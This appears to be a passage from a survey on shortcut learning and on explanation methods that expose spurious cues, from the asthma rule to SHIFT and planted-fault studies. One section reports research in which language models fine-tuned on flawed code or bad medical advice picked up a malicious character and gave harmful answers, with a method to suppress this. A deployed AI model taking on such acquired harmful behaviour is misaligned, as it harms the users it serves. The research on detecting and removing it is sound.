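To see whether this also happens in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of pictures, adding a cue that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed with it in the other. For a second training set, they repeated the pictures with the agreeing cue until those pictures outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating a picture doesn't make the set harder to fit, so it adds no geometric skew. Networks trained on the second set were still more vulnerable to changes in the cue than those trained on the first, both with handwritten digits and with CIFAR-10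 pictures.

### Theory from 2026

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied how long these preferences last in a two-layer network, using a version of case C. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input matches the label most of the time and is much easier to learn. They proved that the network learns the third input first, and that this hinders learning of the other two. The network gets nearly every example right when the third input matches the label and nearly every example wrong when it doesn't, even with enough data to learn the correct rule if the shortcut were absent.

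The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows, which brings the setting close to case B. With a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the correct rule, although it doesn't forget the shortcut. In that situation, the bias may only delay learning the correct rule.

Other papers from the same year link what networks learn first to the strength of a cue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an almost linear network initially learns a spurious feature faster than the intended one. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), networks first learn the features that vary most across the data. In a version of Colored MNIST, the difference between red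 and green accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the images.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, instead treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A learner has to describe its rule and then correct the rule's mistakes, so it chooses the rule that minimises

length of the rule + N × average extra bits per label

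where N is the number of training examples. In case C, the snow rule costs about 0.29 extra bits per photograph and the shape rule costs none. If the shape rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the better choice at about 7,000 photographs. In case B, the snow rule makes no mistakes, so snow remains the better choice however many photographs there are. This could help to explain why CLIP models hardly improved on unusual backgrounds when they had five times as much data of the same kind.

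More data can even make a model less reliable. Marty and colleagues added small watermarks to coloured digits. The watermarks helped predict the labels in training but took a lot of memorising. Their theory implies that a learner would use the watermarks only if it had a lot of data. They report that real networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. Here, simplicity bias protects a model from a complicated shortcut. However, the length of a rule depends on the learner describing it, so the theory doesn't measure simplicity independently of the network.

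### Where the fault lies

The argument that a shortcut is a case of mismatched objectives has four steps:

1. The makers want a model that works on the photographs it will meet in use.
2. Training minimises the average loss on the training photographs.
3. A rule about snow can have a low loss on those photographs and still fail in use.
4. The training objective therefore leaves out part of what the makers want, which makes it a mismatched objective in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense.

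The obvious objection is that the fault lay in the data rather than the loss, since the loss penalises wrong answers, as the makers want. If snow had been equally common behind wolves and huskies, the same loss would have favoured shape in all three cases.

This disagreement is partly about what "objective" means. The training objective is an average over particular examples, so changing the photographs also changes the objective. If "objective" means only the formula for the loss, the objection is correct. The two sides also tend to have different cases in mind.

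The argument fits case A best, because snow really is the better predictor there, and a learner that minimises the loss more successfully will rely on it more consistently. The objection fits too, because the photographs make snow the better predictor. Both sides can agree that the fault does not lie in the learner.

In case B, the fourth step is weaker. The objective favours neither snow nor shape, because the data contain no wolves on grass and no huskies in snow. Pezeshki and colleagues nevertheless attribute part of the problem to the learner. They discuss a thought experiment in which a network studies a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. In their view, the problem is that the network stops learning once it has learned the arrows, although the book contains enough to teach it chess. They see no harm in its learning the arrows as well.

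This seems right if later games lack the arrows, since a network that had learned both could still play. But if later arrows pointed to bad moves, nothing in the book would have taught the network to ignore them. Only more data, or an assumption from outside the data, could determine whether it should follow the arrows.

The argument fails in case C, because the rule with the lowest loss is the one the makers want. The data also contained exceptions that a better learner could have used, so this is the clearest case of a fault in the learner. Even so, changing the data may be enough to fix it. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that in their tasks, linear classifiers stop relying on the spurious cue once both kinds of skew are gone. However, *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can harm some groups even if the data are balanced and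 contain no obvious shortcut, because one group is more complex for the model to learn.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that researchers who study the same problem under different names, such as "simplicity bias" and "invariant risk minimization", mostly cite work from their own field. This may help prolong the dispute, because researchers who work mainly on simplicity bias tend to see faults in the learner, while those who work on invariance tend to see them in the data.

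Real datasets can also be hard to assign to one case. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. It was right 94.6 per cent of the time overall but only 40.4 per cent of the time for blond men, who made up 0.85 per cent of the training photographs. This looks like case C, because hair colour is plainly visible, but it may also be partly case A. When their modified training raised accuracy for blond men to 83.2 per cent, overall accuracy fell to 91.6 per cent. The modification itself may have caused some of that drop, or the network may have been unable to identify hair colour perfectly, in which case a person's sex gave it useful information, as in case A.

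## How explanation methods have uncovered shortcuts

A model's makers can fix a shortcut only once they know which cue the model relies on, whether the shortcut comes from the data or from the learner. LIME can point to a cue behind one prediction at a time. Other methods describe a whole model or a whole class of inputs, and they differ in how much a person must already suspect about the shortcut.

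### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several American institutions tested machine learning as a way to predict pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers nevertheless decided not to use them on patients, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) explains why.

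Another method in the study produced readable if-then rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the records because, according to Caruana and colleagues, such patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. This explanation apparently came from the doctors on the project. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, written for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana recalls asking them about the rule and being told that it was probably a true pattern.

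The rule was dangerous because a model that had learned it would have recommended sending people with asthma home, depriving them of the care that made the rule true. The labels recorded whether patients died after the treatment they received, but the hospitals needed to know who would die without it. As with Amazon's hiring tool, the fault lay in the labels, so adding more patients from the same records would not have exposed it. Caruana (2022) points out in slides that the same model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under normal care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

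The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. They knew how to correct this, for instance by removing the asthma feature, but they could not tell what else might be wrong. If pregnant women had also received intensive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could change the weight by hand.

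Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a generalised additive model, which is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve that the algorithm learns from the data and that people can plot. In logistic regression, every curve would be a straight line. Caruana and colleagues also included ten terms that each depend on two features, such as age and cancer.

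Suppose one patient in ten dies, which makes the baseline −2.2 in log-odds. The model adds 0.35 for a patient aged 86 and about 1 for a fever above 41.5 °C. If the patient's other features add nothing, the total is −0.85, which corresponds to a 30 per cent risk of death. Because the total is a simple sum, a reader can see how much each feature contributed.

On a dataset of 14,199 patients with 46 features, the new model also learned that asthma lowers the risk. Caruana and colleagues could repair it by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions overall. They also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, patterns that were missed in the 1990s study. They suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but had not yet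 investigated.

Using the readable model reduced accuracy little, if at all. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The comparison doesn't include the neural networks from the 1990s, which Caruana and colleagues mention had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset. That margin would put the networks roughly level with the additive model.

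A person can find such a rule without suspecting asthma in advance, but must read all the terms and know enough to notice a strange one. Anyone might question the asthma rule, but questioning the one about chest pain takes more medical knowledge. The features also need to mean something to a person, and there can't be too many of them. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, which predicted hospital readmission, with more than 4,000 terms. That was too many to discuss in full, so they showed the six most important terms for each of three patients.

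The curves also describe correlations rather than causes. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the curves of related features. If the developers retrained the model without asthma, the curve for a feature such as wheezing might show part of the same pattern.

### The copyright tag

An additive model of a photograph would have a curve for every pixel, which is too many to interpret. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used attributions instead in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, comparing two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes a statistical summary of small patches of the picture and passes it to a linear classifier.

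The network was better overall. Its mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't, was 72 per cent, against 60 for the other classifier. For horses, however, the two were almost equal, at 81.6 and 80.5 per cent.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to see which pixels mattered. This method starts with the model's output and passes it back through the layers, dividing it at each step in proportion to what each unit contributed:

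Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is what unit i in the layer below contributed to it. If a unit with a relevance of 2 received contributions of 3 and 1 from two units, those units get 1.5 and 0.5. At the end, every pixel has a score, and the scores add up to the output. A relevance map displays these scores as a picture.

The network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it detected a horse. Removing the tag made virtually no difference to the network's output. These edits are better evidence than the maps because they show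 the tag's effect directly, whether or not the maps are accurate.

Differences in design and training may explain why only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. It summarises different regions of a picture separately, so it can easily use a mark that always appears in the same corner. The deep network had already learned to recognise many animals from ImageNet before it was trained on these photographs.

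Looking through maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues devised a way to sort them, which they call spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy):

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps with spectral clustering, which links each map to those it resembles and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
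4. Use the eigenvalues, numbers calculated from these links, to judge how distinct the groups are. If the maps fell into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. A large jump from one eigenvalue to the next therefore suggests clearly separate groups.

A person then examines the groups. The horse maps formed four groups. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the copyright tag in the remaining two, one with upright pictures and the other with wide ones.

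Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag from individual maps, so finding it again mainly showed that SpRAy worked. SpRAy also revealed a new shortcut, this one in the deep network, which the researchers had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by eye. The network only accepts square pictures, so the software had filled in the margins by repeating the pixels at the border. In pictures of aeroplanes, the margins were mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use them as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing how the software filled the margins strongly affected the network's output.

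SpRAy doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular cue, but someone has to recognise what the maps in a group have in common and decide whether the model should use it. That decision can be a matter of judgement, since the hurdles aren't part of a horse but are reasonable evidence of one. The cue must also leave a recognisable trace in the maps, which a tag that is always in a corner does but a tint over the whole picture probably would not. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy performed poorly with complex features and with data in which some groups were very small.

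Lapuschkin and colleagues note that nobody had spotted the tags for almost a decade, and take this as clear evidence that studying a model's behaviour alone does not work. That conclusion is too strong, because a test on horse images from another collection might well have revealed that the classifier was unreliable, although it would not have identified the tag as the reason.

### Testing for a named concept

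A relevance map shows which parts of an image a model relies on, but not what it detects there. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that tests for a concept wherever it appears in the image.

Suppose someone suspects that a network uses snow to recognise wolves. They collect pictures of snow (Kim and colleagues used only 30 per concept in some experiments) and a set of random pictures. They run both sets through the network and record the activity in one layer as a list of numbers for each picture. They then train a linear classifier to use these numbers to tell the two sets apart. The concept vector, v, has length 1, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the snow side.

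The sensitivity of the "wolf" score to snow in a picture x is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the layer's activity, h is the function that turns this activity into the "wolf" score, and ∇h lists how fast the score rises as each number in the activity increases. S is therefore the rate at which the score rises when the activity moves towards snow. If the layer had only two numbers, with ∇h = (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), S would be 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so slightly more snow would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of wolf pictures for which S is positive. If that holds for 90 pictures out of 100, the score is 0.9.

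Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, but it may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. They applied TCAV to two widely used image networks and found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

The score only counts how often an effect is positive, so a concept that slightly raises the "wolf" score in every picture scores 1. The vector also reflects anything else that the example pictures share. Kim and colleagues made a vector for the concept "CEO" and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, which Kim and colleagues connect with the suits and ties that chief executives may wear. Changing the random pictures would not remove this kind of association, because the concept pictures stay the same.

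TCAV can test for concepts that don't correspond to any patch of pixels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of testing whether a person being a woman affects how strongly a model predicts "doctor". But the user has to think of the concept first and find examples of it, so someone would have had to suspect tags already to find the copyright tag this way. A user can try many concepts, as Kim and colleagues did with colours, textures, objects, gender and race, but the results cover only the concepts tested.

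### Removing gender from a profession classifier

A sparse autoencoder can provide such a list from the model itself. Language models represent each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, the activity of a layer. As Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) explain in *AdaptiveK*, one of these numbers typically responds to several unrelated concepts, and the model seems to store more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction. The sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites the activity as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, give the standard equations:

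f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the layer's activity, f(x) is the list of feature values, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from those features. The weights W and the constants b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In a simple version, training minimises

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

The first part keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes most features to zero. The weights in W_dec must stay at a fixed size, or the autoencoder could shrink the feature values without using fewer features. To find out what a feature means, people look at the texts in which it is active.

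In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) used these features to correct a classifier, with a method called SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming). They tested it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender matched profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

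SHIFT works as follows:

1. Train the classifier on the biased set and find the autoencoder features that most affect its answers.
2. Have a person examine each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If desired, retrain the classifier on the remaining features.

In SHIFT, a person inspects the features a classifier relies on and picks out those irrelevant to its task, which are then removed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a feature that detects feminine pronouns, which is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. Marks and colleagues report that SHIFT almost completely removed the classifier's dependence on gender, and that most of the improvement came from removing the chosen features. For comparison, they also removed the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender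 on the balanced set. Even without retraining, the person's choices worked just as well, although they were made without the balanced set.

The user therefore must understand the task well enough to judge each feature, but doesn't need gender labels or examples of male nurses. Marks and colleagues had an advantage because they had built the training set and knew that gender was the misleading cue. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* also describes software that automatically searches large collections of text for consistent behaviours and finds the features behind each one. People then don't have to choose which behaviours to examine, but they still have to decide whether each one is wanted.

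An autoencoder can also miss a shortcut, because its reconstruction is never perfect and a concept that is rare in its training data may end up in the error. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes autoencoders trained to capture rare concepts. In a repeat of the profession experiment with one of these, profession accuracy rose by a further 1.7 per cent, and the new features accounted for part of what had previously been error.

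Researchers have since turned SHIFT into an automatic test for comparing autoencoders. In the version that *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes, a second classifier trained to predict gender replaces the person. The software removes the features that contribute most to its predictions and measures the effect on the profession classifier. The spurious correlation removal score is

(accuracy after removal − baseline accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − baseline accuracy)

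with all three accuracies measured on balanced data. The baseline is the biased classifier. The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data, which *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses as an upper bound in the same task. If the baseline is 62 per cent, the oracle 94 and the accuracy after removal 86, the score is 24/32, or 0.75. A score of 0 means that the removal didn't help, and a negative score means that it did harm. The score is unreliable if the bias was small to begin with. With a baseline of 90 and an oracle of 92, a change of one point in accuracy moves the score by 0.5.

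A high score shows that an autoencoder separates gender from profession, but it doesn't show that anyone would have discovered that the classifier relied on gender. Calculating the score requires gender labels, and someone who has those labels could use them to retrain the classifier and correct it.

The score also depends on which autoencoder is used. Brzozowski and Chung report that about 20 per cent of the features in a standard autoencoder with roughly 4,000 features are never active, and that autoencoders trained from different random starting points often learn quite different features. They propose a constraint on the weights that reduces both problems. The constraint also raised the removal score for a small language model, Pythia 160M, but for the larger Gemma 2 2B it did so only when more than about 110 features were active at once. A cue that one autoencoder isolates in a single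 feature may therefore be spread across several in another, making it harder for a person to recognise.

### Reading the change in the weights

SHIFT examines what is active inside a model. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues instead look at what further training changed, which is how they identified the malicious character that a language model picked up from examples of flawed code. They use a common technique called LoRA, which leaves each of the model's original weight matrices alone and learns a change, ΔW, to add to it. ΔW is roughly the sum of small pushes from the training examples. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat each push as having two parts, one from the spurious factor and one from the task, and make three assumptions about them:

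- The spurious factor pushes in the same direction in every example, and only the strength varies.
- The task is complex, so its pushes are spread over many directions.
- The spurious factor pushes much harder on average than the task, because the model does not expect to find the two together.

If so, the spurious pushes add up while the task's are spread out, and the strongest direction in ΔW should belong to the spurious factor. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds this direction as a pair of vectors, u for the matrix's output and v for its input. Writing u* and v* for the true direction of the spurious factor, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that

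|u · u*| × |v · v*| ≥ 1 − 2T / (S√r) − (a term that shrinks as examples are added)

T is the size of the average push from the task, S is the average strength of the spurious push, and r is the number of directions the task is spread over. A value of 1 on the left side means a perfect match. If S is five times T and r is 16, the match is at least 0.9, ignoring the last term. If S equals T and r is 4, the lower limit is 0, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

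To remove the factor, they train the model once, record u and v for each matrix, and discard the trained model. They then train again from the original model, subtracting each update's component along the recorded direction. Unlike setting a feature to zero, this preserves what the model had already learned in that direction and only prevents further training from increasing its reliance on that direction.

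They also tested the method on two datasets besides the flawed code. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on bad medical advice made 2.7 per cent of its answers to general questions harmful, and the method reduced this to 0.5 per cent. They trained the same model on Reddit posts about personal finance, 70 per cent of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. On unrelated political topics, the probability of a right-leaning answer rose from 0.34 to 0.47 after ordinary training, but only to 0.40 with the method.

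Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also say that the method improved the financial advice. Its content scored 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.77 after ordinary training. But the model had scored 1.69 before any training on the posts, so both trained versions gave worse advice than the original.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose three datasets that plausibly met their assumptions, and in each one the strongest direction stood out clearly from the others. This supports the idea of a single dominant factor, but a simple and uniform task could produce the same pattern. They argue that when the spurious factor isn't dominant, the method rightly fails to identify it. But their procedure always finds a strongest direction and blocks it. If the task depended on that direction, blocking it would make the task harder to learn.

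They do suggest inspecting the direction and using knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove it. The user therefore doesn't have to name the spurious factor or label examples of it, but does need some reason to think that one factor runs through almost all the training data and outweighs the task. The user also has to work out what the direction means from a pair of vectors with no description.

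## Whether explanations reveal shortcuts nobody suspected

Explanations are meant to act as a safeguard by letting people see what a model relies on, so that they notice when it relies on the wrong thing, even something they had never considered. The asthma rule and the copyright tag both came to light this way. But researchers publish the shortcuts they find, and nobody knows how many others the same methods missed. Some people also had reason to suspect a shortcut before they saw an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues had planted the snow shortcut in their wolf photographs themselves, and 12 of their 27 students guessed it before seeing an explanation. A fairer test would give models with known faults to people who don't know what the faults are.

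### Planted faults in X-rays and dog photographs

Adebayo and colleagues imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a tag the hospital puts on its images. They tested whether she would be able to tell from explanations that something was wrong.

The researchers used hand X-rays, which the model had to sort into five stages from infancy to after puberty, knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, they chose one class and added a signal to its training images. The signal was a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag read "MGH" and marked children who had not reached puberty.

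To check that a network had really learned to rely on a signal, they calculated its spurious score:

score = P(the model predicts class j with the signal, given that it predicted another class without it)

Here j is the class that carried the signal in training. For example, if a network predicts a class other than "pre-puberty" for 200 untagged X-rays, and switches to "pre-puberty" for 180 of them once a tag is added, its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

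They then explained both sorts of network with four attribution methods, with TCAV and with influence functions. Influence functions estimate how much each training image affected the model's loss on a given test image, and rank the training images accordingly. Three measures summarise how useful the explanations were:

- **Known signal detection** compares a spurious network's explanation of an image containing the signal with an ideal explanation that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
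- **Cause for concern** compares the explanations of a spurious and a normal network for images without the signal. A high value is bad, because nothing in the explanations would alert the engineer.
- **False alarm** compares the explanations of a spurious and a normal network for images with the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal network would look as guilty as the spurious one.

For attributions, all three use an index of visual similarity on which identical pictures score 1. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four attribution methods for the hand X-rays.

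| Measure | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.51 |

The attributions highlighted the tag when it was there, but they largely missed the blur, even though the researchers knew exactly where it was.

The attribution methods also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. In the dog photographs, normal networks' attributions for tagged images scored 0.73 to 0.81 for similarity to the ideal explanation for a network that relies on the tag. The networks that did rely on it scored hardly any better, at 0.71 to 0.88. With the simplest method, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes, the normal networks scored higher (0.76 against 0.71). Someone looking only at the highlighted tag could not have told whether the network was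 using it.

The evidence on unknown signals is less clear. For the tag, three of the four methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39 on cause for concern, a measure of similarity, so the spurious and normal networks' attributions looked rather different even on ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. They may well be right, since two normal networks might also produce attributions that differ this much, and the engineer has only one network to examine. But a low similarity score doesn't show that she would see nothing wrong.

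This measure also assumes that the engineer looks only at images without the signal. Often she would have some images with it, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag. The attributions would then highlight the tag, and she would have to wonder why.

TCAV failed in a different way. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when Adebayo and colleagues tested for these directly, and it did not wrongly flag the normal networks. But when they tested the hand X-ray networks using only six anatomical concepts that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and certain finger joints, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal networks. An engineer who chose sensible medical concepts would have got reassuring results. They also tried ACE, a variant that cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts, so nobody has to name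 any. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

Influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction, were useful only if the user started from a test image containing the spurious signal. The top-ranked training images then tended to contain it too. A common check on these rankings is whether the top images belong to the same class as the test image. Networks that relied on the spurious signal did better on this check than normal ones, so the check could make a faulty network look more trustworthy.

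### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the rest nothing. The table shows the median ratings. SmoothGrad is an attribution method that averages the results for many noisy copies of an image.

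| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people who were not warned did not clearly reject the spurious model with any explanation method, and that people who were warned rejected it only with TCAV. That is a fair reading if the question is whether explanations would have kept a faulty model out of use, because a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale.

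But the explanations did have some effect. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one, while people who saw no explanation gave both a 4. The difference between the two groups' ratings of the spurious model was significant. A drop from 4 to 3 might prompt a careful team to investigate. Influence functions lowered the rating of the normal model too, which suggests that they made people more suspicious in general rather than helping them detect the problem.

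Medians on a five-point scale are also a crude measure. People who received a warning but no explanation gave the normal model a median rating of 3 and the spurious model a 4, which makes little sense as a judgement of quality. The students in the wolf experiment did much better, but they had an easier task.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to the three measures. Their scales differ between types of explanation, so nobody can use them to compare attributions with influence functions, for example. They are also hard to interpret. When Cardozo and colleagues made attributions out of pure noise, these scored 0.965 on known signal detection, against 1.000 for perfect ones. (This must depend on the kind of noise, because Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between two random images.)

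Cardozo and colleagues replaced the person with a classifier, which works as follows:

1. Train 100 networks on images with a planted signal and 100 on clean images.
2. Explain the predictions of 70 networks from each group.
3. Train a classifier to tell from an explanation which group its network belongs to.
4. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks.

The classifier's accuracy is the explainer divergence score. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The idea comes from information theory, where the lowest average loss that any classifier could reach on this task is

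loss = 1 − D

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures in bits how far apart two distributions are. It would be 0 if spurious and clean networks produced the same distribution of explanations, so that the classifier could do no better than chance, and 1 if their explanations never overlapped, so that it could always be right. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead because their classifiers were rarely good enough to estimate D reliably.

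The method was tested on dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of computer-generated images of simple shapes. The signals were a square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole image.

| Collection and signal | Attributions | Influential examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
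| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5. More surprisingly, the classifier often succeeded with images that didn't contain the signal and belonged to classes that had never carried it. For attributions on 3dshapes, its accuracy on such images was at least 98 per cent, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these attributions that a person could use as a clue.

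This is consistent with the results of Adebayo and colleagues, who studied whether a person notices the fault. The divergence score measures whether the explanation contains any trace of it. The classifier had learned from explanations of 140 networks, with labels showing which ones were spurious. An engineer with a single network has no such labels and no other networks to compare it with, so she might see a slightly unusual attribution without having any reason to think it unusual.

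The trace in the attributions may not even point to the spurious signal. A network that can rely on a stripe has less need to learn the shapes, so its attributions for every shape could look different. Cardozo and colleagues similarly suggest that a spurious correlation may affect the features a network extracts for unrelated classes. This effect would also explain why the spurious and normal networks in the X-ray study had such different attributions for ordinary images.

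"Unknown" therefore means something weaker in this study. The signal was unknown to anyone looking at a single explanation, but the classifier had trained on networks with that signal. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each signal, so the scores don't show whether a classifier could detect a kind of shortcut that was absent from its training. If it could, people might use it to screen new models.

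### Searches that suggest their own suspects

If people struggle to recognise an unexpected shortcut, software could draw up a list of candidates for them. UNMASK, the method from Ravuru and Srivastava that asks a language model for surface patterns, does this for text classifiers. The language model writes each pattern as a rule that a computer can run, such as whether the second sentence contains "never". The software keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. To find out whether the classifier uses a pattern, a language model then rewrites some of the texts to remove it while keeping the correct answer the same. The measure of reliance is the average of

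Δp = p(label | rewritten text) − p(label | original text)

If removing "never" lowers the probability of "contradiction" from 0.80 to 0.65, Δp is −0.15. In a check of 100 rewritten texts, 94 kept the correct answer.

For natural language inference, UNMASK selected ten patterns from MultiNLI. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence combined with "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten. A strong correlation in the data therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned a shortcut. For reviews labelled as positive or negative, Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 patterns and confirmed none. They expected this because the task is about words that express an opinion.

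In a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, UNMASK found terms for six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, missing only "male" and "female". A search for single words associated with toxicity had found only insults. Ravuru and Srivastava used their patterns to retrain part of a BERT classifier on balanced groups. This raised its worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst) from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent. An earlier study had reached 70.1 per cent with groups labelled by hand.

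It is less clear that UNMASK can find shortcuts nobody suspects. Researchers had known for years that models for this task rely on negation and on words shared by the two sentences, and the language model that proposed these patterns may well have been trained on text about them. The method also can't find shortcuts, such as a topic or a writing style, that don't fit a simple rule. When several patterns occur in the same text, UNMASK usually removes them together, so Δp may overstate the effect of each one.

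Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, start from the classifier's behaviour instead. Their software silences parts of a recording to find which moments most affect the classifier's output. It keeps the most important tenth and uses six audio-language models to describe it. Another language model then summarises the descriptions for 30 recordings of each class, and the software keeps any concept that comes up for at least three of the six models.

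They trained classifiers to recognise five sounds, using recordings in which each target sound always occurred with a particular second sound. They then tested each classifier on recordings with and without the second sound. Each score below is the average of the share of target recordings the classifier recognised and the share of other recordings it correctly rejected, so guessing would score about 0.5.

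| Target | Companion | Score with companion | Score without | Concept found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
| Bird | Wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car | Male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male Speech" |
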